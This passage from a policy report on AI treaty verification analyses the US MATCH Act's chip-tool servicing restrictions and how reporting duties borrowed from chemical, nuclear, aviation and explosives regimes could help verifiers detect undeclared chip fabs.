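| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence required, with refusal as the policy | Licence required, with no clear policy of refusal | American permission required |
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
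| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | Not reported |

The June wording is ambiguous. It explicitly says that agencies should presume against export licences, but agencies are only asked to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard". A strict official could read that as a presumption against servicing too.

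The June version also exempts existing fabs in China from the countrywide controls if their owners are based outside China and the other countries of concern. Engineers could therefore keep visiting Korean-owned and Taiwanese-owned fabs there, but China would probably not hide a production line in one of them.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July, members of Congress were trying to add the bill and two others on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures inside it have an unusually good chance of becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell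 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. As of 5 December, Congress still planned to hold the final vote before its holiday recess, according to 商傳媒's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令* (2026).

### The arguments for and against a servicing ban

Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort to pass the bill in the Senate, argues that the United States has to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China to stop it from building its own chip industry, 商傳媒 reports. Backers of the bill also say that allies' weaker rules leave gaps and put American toolmakers at a disadvantage. A ban on new sales would not affect the hundreds of DUV machines already in China, but rules on servicing and parts could.

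The Dutch government objects mainly to being overruled. It told Politico that the US bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it passed anyway, he planned to consider countermeasures and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

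Dutch members of parliament have also warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). 驱动之家 reports that Fouquet makes a similar argument, saying that if you put people in a desert and cut off their food, they will start growing their own.

ASML has up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+, roughly what it might lose if it stopped doing business in China altogether. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10% of ASML's revenue in 2028, according to 商傳媒. ASML's financial interest doesn't make Fouquet's argument wrong, and YMTC's experience gives it some support. But that experience also suggests that losing service can slow a fab's expansion without stopping production, and many of the bill's backers may hope only for that slowdown.

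### What a ban would cost a verifier

Fouquet comes closest to saying that a ban would also remove useful observers. At the Semafor event, he said that ASML knows the state of its machines accurately because it services them, and that it would lose "control" of them if it left. But he was talking about ASML's hold over its machines and customers, not about checking a treaty. Neither the bill's American backers nor the Dutch government appears to have raised the loss of witnesses for a future AI treaty, so what follows is an inference.

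The bill would drive out the most useful witnesses. On paper, it would require anyone who services a listed fab, including a Chinese repair firm, to hold a licence. The Chinese firm would probably ignore the requirement, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers would comply and leave. The remaining engineers would be those whom no home state could summon.

Whether that is a price worth paying depends on how much the ban slows the fab and how likely the engineers were to reveal anything. Suppose that a hidden line inside a declared fab keeps running until someone exposes it, and that satellites, defectors and other sources have a 10% chance of exposing it each year. With a servicing ban, the line would last 10 years on average. Suppose that without a ban, a verifier interviews 30 engineers who have a 79% chance between them of reporting the line each year, as in the earlier example. The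 chance that somebody exposes it in a given year is then

1 − 0.90 × 0.21 ≈ 81%,

and the line would last only about 1.2 years. To leave the state with fewer hidden chips in total, a ban would have to cut the line's output by 88%.

The ban looks much better if engineers are unlikely to speak. The middle row of the table is based on an assumed 60% chance that the host has permanently silenced all the engineers.

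| If engineers keep visiting | Average life of the hidden line | Cut in output at which a ban does better |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interviews them, and together they have a 1% chance a year of exposing it | 9.2 years | 8% |
| A verifier interviews them, but the host may have silenced them all | 6.5 years | 35% |
| A verifier interviews them, and they speak freely | 1.2 years | 88% |

The first row is closest to the situation in 2026, when there is no treaty and nobody is interviewing the engineers. Congress would lose few reports of hidden fabs by sending the engineers home, so by this comparison even a small drop in output might justify the ban. Under a treaty with regular interviews, the same ban could lose more than it gains. In the example of the fab with 40 lithography machines, the fab had lost between a sixth and just over half of its machines five years after a ban, a range that extends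 above and below the 35% in the middle row.

The calculation leaves out two factors that partly offset each other. Engineers' visits may be worth less than the table suggests, because a report might not shut down the line at once, as Japan's long denial in the Toshiba affair shows. But a ban would also push the fab to train its own technicians and buy domestic machines, and 快科技 expects Chinese fabs to keep that ability even if the policy later changes. If a treaty came into force after the ban had expired, China might have little reason to invite the toolmakers' engineers back.

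Home states could reduce the damage by acting before a ban took effect. They could have toolmakers record the location, configuration and main part numbers of every machine at the affected fabs, and interview the engineers who had worked there. A verifier could use that record for years, especially for large lithography machines that are hard to move, though each upgrade with second-hand parts would make it less accurate.

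The milder rule reported in December could preserve some access, because officials could attach reporting conditions to repair licences, as the Netherlands could with licences for parts. They might also license safety work and basic maintenance while refusing upgrades. Engineers would still see the machines without improving them, but a fab that got only basic maintenance might decide the visits weren't worth the exposure.

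The MATCH Act would itself create a need for such reports. The June version requires agencies to send Congress an annual list of all key Chinese fabs and their owners, and to give companies a confidential way to supply information for the list. Toolmakers could supply a great deal, but only while their engineers still visited the fabs.

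## Which existing duties to report or give interviews could a treaty copy?

Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow from laws that already require people in other industries to report what they see at work or answer inspectors' questions. The closest models are laws on chemical plants, nuclear equipment, aircraft maintenance and the sale of chemicals that bomb-makers can use. None of them mentions chip fabs, so any claim about how they would work there is an inference.

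### Interviews at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants. They may interview any of a plant's personnel to establish relevant facts, according to the treaty text in *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Officials of the inspected state sit in on the interviews and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists, the state receives the question in writing and replies. If a state refuses an interview or stops someone from answering, the inspectors may note that in their report.

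An engineer is unlikely to describe a hidden production line in front of an official from the state that hid it. It is also unclear whether a toolmaker's visiting engineer would count as one of the fab's personnel. The convention's rule for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons is broader. It lets inspectors interview eyewitnesses and medical staff, according to Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. An AI treaty would do better to copy that wording, because it covers people who saw something relevant regardless of where they work.

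The convention also requires each member to make the banned activities crimes and to apply those laws to its own nationals anywhere in the world (OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Article VII). An AI treaty could likewise oblige the Netherlands to punish a Dutch engineer who knowingly installed machines in an undeclared fab in another country, even if the host state allowed it. But Article VII does not require states to punish people for failing to report banned activities, so a duty to report would need its own clause.

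Governments can pass such treaty duties on to companies. If another state doubts American compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the United States has ten days to reply. Under BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, American companies have five working days to supply relevant information after an official request. A toolmaker could probably look up one machine's service history in that time.

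### Exports of nuclear equipment

Many states have signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access than their basic nuclear inspection agreements do. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes the protocol's two technical lists. States declare the activities on the first list once a year, with the scale of operations at each location. Every quarter, they report exports of the equipment and material on the second list, and they report imports if the IAEA asks. The version for EU states, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, requires export reports to include the identity and quantity of the items and the place where the buyer intends to use them.

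The IAEA's trade analysts check whether a seller's and a buyer's accounts agree on quantities, dates, addresses and descriptions, and the agency follows up with the state if the analysts find signs of an undeclared transfer (IAEA). The American paperwork, *AP-A through AP-Q various site forms*, has separate forms for reporting exports, confirming imports and reporting that nothing has changed. A treaty could usefully copy the no-change form, because a toolmaker that had signed one couldn't later say it had forgotten to report a change.

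For chip tools, these rules would produce a good list of deliveries. They would miss later moves, as customs data does, so the treaty would have to cover service visits too.

The IAEA has found it harder to get information from companies. *Unfair Trade* (IAEA Bulletin, 2009) reports that a committee considered proposals to give the agency more information about purchase enquiries, refused exports and what commercial suppliers knew, but could not agree on any recommendations. The agency has instead relied on willing governments to put it in touch with companies that volunteer such information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) also describes a scheme under which states voluntarily send the IAEA extra trade data, including shipping routes and deals too small for the compulsory reports. Voluntary reporting is of limited use against a hidden fab,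 since a host state or customer hiding one would press the toolmaker not to report it.

### Mechanics and chemical sellers

The closest existing law to a duty on field-service engineers covers aircraft maintenance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires anyone who maintains or modifies an aircraft or its parts under European oversight to report events that may be a significant risk to safety. Mechanics, including contractors, have 72 hours to tell the company that employs them or uses their services, and the company then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. The reportable events are on an official list, and each report must include the date, the place and the aircraft's serial number. Events involving an EU-registered aircraft count even if they happen outside the EU.

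The regulation also protects people who report. Companies must have someone handle the reports independently, and national databases may not contain names. Subject to national criminal law, authorities don't prosecute people for unintentional breaches that they learn of only through a report. Neither the employer nor the customer may punish the reporter. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk, and they don't stop third parties from suing.

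A treaty could copy the aviation rule's deadlines and list of events almost unchanged, but its protections for people who report would be harder to copy. The EU can stop an airline in Paris from punishing a mechanic for reporting, but it can't stop a fab in Shanghai from banning an engineer who does the same. Authorities may also use aviation reports only to improve safety, never to assign blame, whereas a treaty verifier would want reports to find out who had broken the rules. The verifier could still promise not to use a report against the engineer who made it. That promise should probably go further than the aviation rule and cover an engineer who knowingly worked on a hidden line but reported it promptly.

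A 2019 EU regulation requires sellers to report suspicious transactions in explosives precursors. These are ordinary products, such as strong hydrogen peroxide, that people can turn into bombs. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for or wants an unusual amount. According to the European Parliament, sellers and online marketplaces must report a deal within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious, even if the sale never happened, and may refuse to sell. Each country has a contact point open day and night.

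This EU rule would suit a toolmaker's sales and spare-parts staff better than its engineers, because they see declined installations and surplus orders for parts, and can report from the home state, where the host can't easily reach them. The rule also covers thefts and significant disappearances of chemicals. A treaty could similarly require fab owners to report missing machines. An owner who had quietly moved one would then have to lie about it.

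| Model | Who has the duty | What it covers | Who receives the information, and when | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant interviews | The inspected state, which must allow them | Facts relevant to the inspection | Inspectors, during their visit | The interview rule gives witnesses none |
| Nuclear export reports | The exporting state | Listed equipment and material | IAEA, every quarter | No individual has to report to the IAEA |
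| Aviation reports | Mechanics, pilots and others, then their companies | Listed safety risks | The company within 72 hours, the authorities within another 72 | Limits on prosecution and retaliation |
| Explosives precursor reports | Sellers and online marketplaces | Suspicious deals, thefts and disappearances | National contact point, within 24 hours for suspicious deals | Sellers may refuse the deal |

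### Three designs for chip toolmakers

A treaty could combine these parts in several ways. In the simplest, every toolmaker would send its home government a yearly declaration of its installed base and service visits, and the government would pass it on to the verifier. Another design would give the verifier a right to interview named engineers in their home state. A third would give all engineers a protected channel for reporting concerns directly.

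Company declarations would provide the most regular evidence. Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to comparing information from several sources, and a toolmaker's list would give the verifier something to compare with the host state's list. She suggests a similar inventory of data-centre hardware. She rates it as hard to achieve for now because no international body can demand one, but an AI treaty would create a body with that power.

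If machines move at random times during the year, a verifier relying on yearly declarations would wait six months on average to learn of a move, even if the toolmaker knew at once. Quarterly reports would cut the average wait to about six weeks. Under the aviation deadlines, a visit report could reach the home government within six days. The best version would therefore be a full list once a year, with visit reports in between.

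Interviews would reveal more about the building, such as a new wall or a corridor that engineers are no longer allowed to use. They would also expose the most trade secrets, such as how the owner arranges production. A home-state official could stop questions that went too far, and should replace the host state's representative, whose presence makes the chemical weapons rule so weak.

The protected channel would probably receive few reports, given how rarely suppliers' staff have come forward. One good report could still be more useful than a year of declarations, particularly if the toolmaker itself was helping to hide a fab.

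| Design | Evidence gained | Danger to the engineer | Trade secrets exposed | How a host could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company declarations | Which machines the toolmaker has serviced, where and when | Low, since the company reports every visit | The number and type of machines in each fab | Forbid the local subsidiary to send visit reports abroad, or use other service firms |
| Interviews in the home state | Layout, unusual requests, answers to follow-up questions | Moderate for visitors who may go back, high for local hires | The most | Stop engineers from travelling, or admit only local hires |
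| Protected channel | Rare but possibly decisive tips | High if the host identifies the source | Little, if reports stay within their subject | Punish anyone it catches |

Company declarations are the best foundation because they don't depend on anyone's courage. If a toolmaker reports every service visit, the host has less reason to look for an informer when inspectors arrive after one of those reports. Interviews would be most useful for following up when declarations don't match, with the protected channel as a backup. A treaty could introduce the three in that order. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

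### An engineer sees an undeclared bay

Suppose an ASML engineer repairs a declared machine at a fab in a state that has joined the treaty. On the way out, she passes an open door and sees two more ASML machines in a bay where she has never worked. She doesn't know, and doesn't need to know, that the host state left this bay out of its declaration. Her visit report has a standard section for any other ASML machines she saw and where they stood, and she fills it in as usual.

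She files the report within three days, and ASML sends it to the Dutch authorities within three more. If they take a day to forward it, the verifier has it within a week of the visit. The verifier compares the report with the host's declaration, which doesn't list the bay. It then asks ASML which machines should be at the fab, and whether any machines of that type have disappeared from its records elsewhere. It also checks whether Lam or Tokyo Electron has reported visits to the same bay.

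In the second week, the verifier interviews the engineer in the Netherlands, along with colleagues who have recently worked at the same fab. They all get the same questions, so her colleagues can't tell who saw what.

On day 14, the verifier asks the host state to explain. Copying the chemical weapons rule would give the host ten days. Several innocent answers are possible, and the verifier could check each of them:

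- The owner has renumbered the bays. Old and new floor plans should show this, and the serial numbers should match machines already on the list.
- The machines are in storage or waiting for installation. They should then have no gas or water connections, and the owner should have papers for their delivery.
- The owner forgot to declare the bay. The host can correct the declaration, but the verifier would still want to see the bay and find out what it has produced.

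The host might also say that the bay is secret for reasons unrelated to AI. That should not prevent an inspection, because the chemical weapons rules already let inspectors look for violations without seeing everything. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors in the bay would mainly need to count the machines and read their serial numbers, so the owner could cover nearly everything else.

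If the host gives no good answer by day 24, an inspection should follow. The convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Under the hour-by-hour schedule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), the inspection starts between 27 and 108 hours after they land. A declared site can qualify for the quick schedule, but the host could argue that a bay outside its declaration needs separate negotiations. If notice is given on day 25, inspectors would enter the bay between day 27 and day 30, about four weeks after the engineer walked past it.

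A determined owner could do a lot in those four weeks. The host has until 12 hours after the inspectors land to start recording vehicles leaving the site, so trucks could leave unrecorded for up to 24 hours after the shortest permitted notice. That is probably too little time to remove two lithography machines without leaving obvious traces, but the ten days allowed for an explanation might be enough. The convention lets a state request an inspection without asking for an explanation first. The verifier should be able to do the same when the evidence is strong, which would bring inspectors into the bay by about day 20.

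Politics could delay the inspection much longer, because under the Chemical Weapons Convention a member state has to request it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that states have not used this right when a great power was protecting the suspected violator. They suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. A machine that the host hadn't explained after ten days could also trigger one.

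The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* instead requires a majority to approve an inspection, which would be 21 votes in a council of that size. If the host and 20 other members voted no or abstained, the inspection would be blocked under the draft's rule but would go ahead under the convention's.

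The inspection notice could still reveal who the engineer is. BIS's rules for chemical inspections require the notice to an American facility to include all appropriate evidence or reasons that the accusing state provided. If a fab's owner read that someone had seen two machines through a door on 3 March, he could identify her from the visitor log. An AI treaty should let the verifier say only that its records don't match the declaration. The inspectors could also visit several bays, as the convention's procedure for choosing buildings at random would allow. This would help protect her identity, but an owner with a hidden bay already knows which bay it is and who has been near it.

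### Would a reporting duty keep engineers out?

The main objection to such duties is that fab owners would not want engineers informing on them. An owner who knows that the toolmaker reports every visit may let the toolmaker's engineers see less or stop calling them, and the reporting duty would then cut off the access the verifier hoped to use.

The usual reply would be that the duty applies to every fab in every treaty party, so an owner couldn't avoid it by choosing Tokyo Electron over Lam. The duty would also fall on the company, so the engineer wouldn't have to decide whether to inform on anyone. Airlines have similarly kept their mechanics even though mechanics have to report defects.

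This reply is fairly convincing for honest fabs. They need their machines repaired, and the host state will already have declared most of what the engineers could report. The arrangement would also help somewhat against a dishonest fab. Its owner would probably stop calling the toolmaker to the hidden bay, but would then have to install and tune the machines there without expert help. Losing that help during installation and tuning seems to have crippled Fujian Jinhua.

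Airline reporting is only a partial model, because an airline wants to know if its aircraft has a cracked wing, whereas a state with a hidden bay gains nothing from a report about it. Such a state would comply on paper while delaying engineers' visas and encouraging toolmakers to hire locally.

China could also steer its fabs towards domestic toolmakers such as NAURA. The duty would apply to NAURA just as it does to Lam in the United States, but NAURA's reports on Chinese fabs would go through the Chinese government, so applying it equally to all companies would not give the verifier an independent witness.

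States outside the treaty have not agreed to the reporting duty, and could punish engineers who carried it out or keep them away. But if toolmakers didn't have to report on fabs in those states, they would be the obvious places to build a secret fab. A compromise would be to require toolmakers to report only what they learn in their home state, such as deliveries and parts orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and forbids its members to trade certain chemicals with non-members. A similar ban on chip tools would drive out the engineers, as the MATCH Act would.

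TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, but few states recognise Taiwan as a country, and China would probably object if Taiwan tried to sign the treaty. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that also involves the United States, and an AI treaty might need something similar.

The reply also has a drawback for the toolmakers' own countries. A duty that covers every fab would include Intel's in the United States and Kioxia's in Japan. Rivals would value knowing how many machines of each type these companies have, and if the verifier is the other treaty party, that information might go straight to China. Countries have shared sensitive facts before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The verifier could also keep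 the toolmakers' lists confidential and tell governments only about discrepancies.

The United States might still ask for an exception for fabs that make military chips. It got a national-security exception when it accepted the Additional Protocol for its nuclear industry. China would then want the same exception, and either country could hide an AI chip line inside an exempt fab, where no toolmaker would have to report it.
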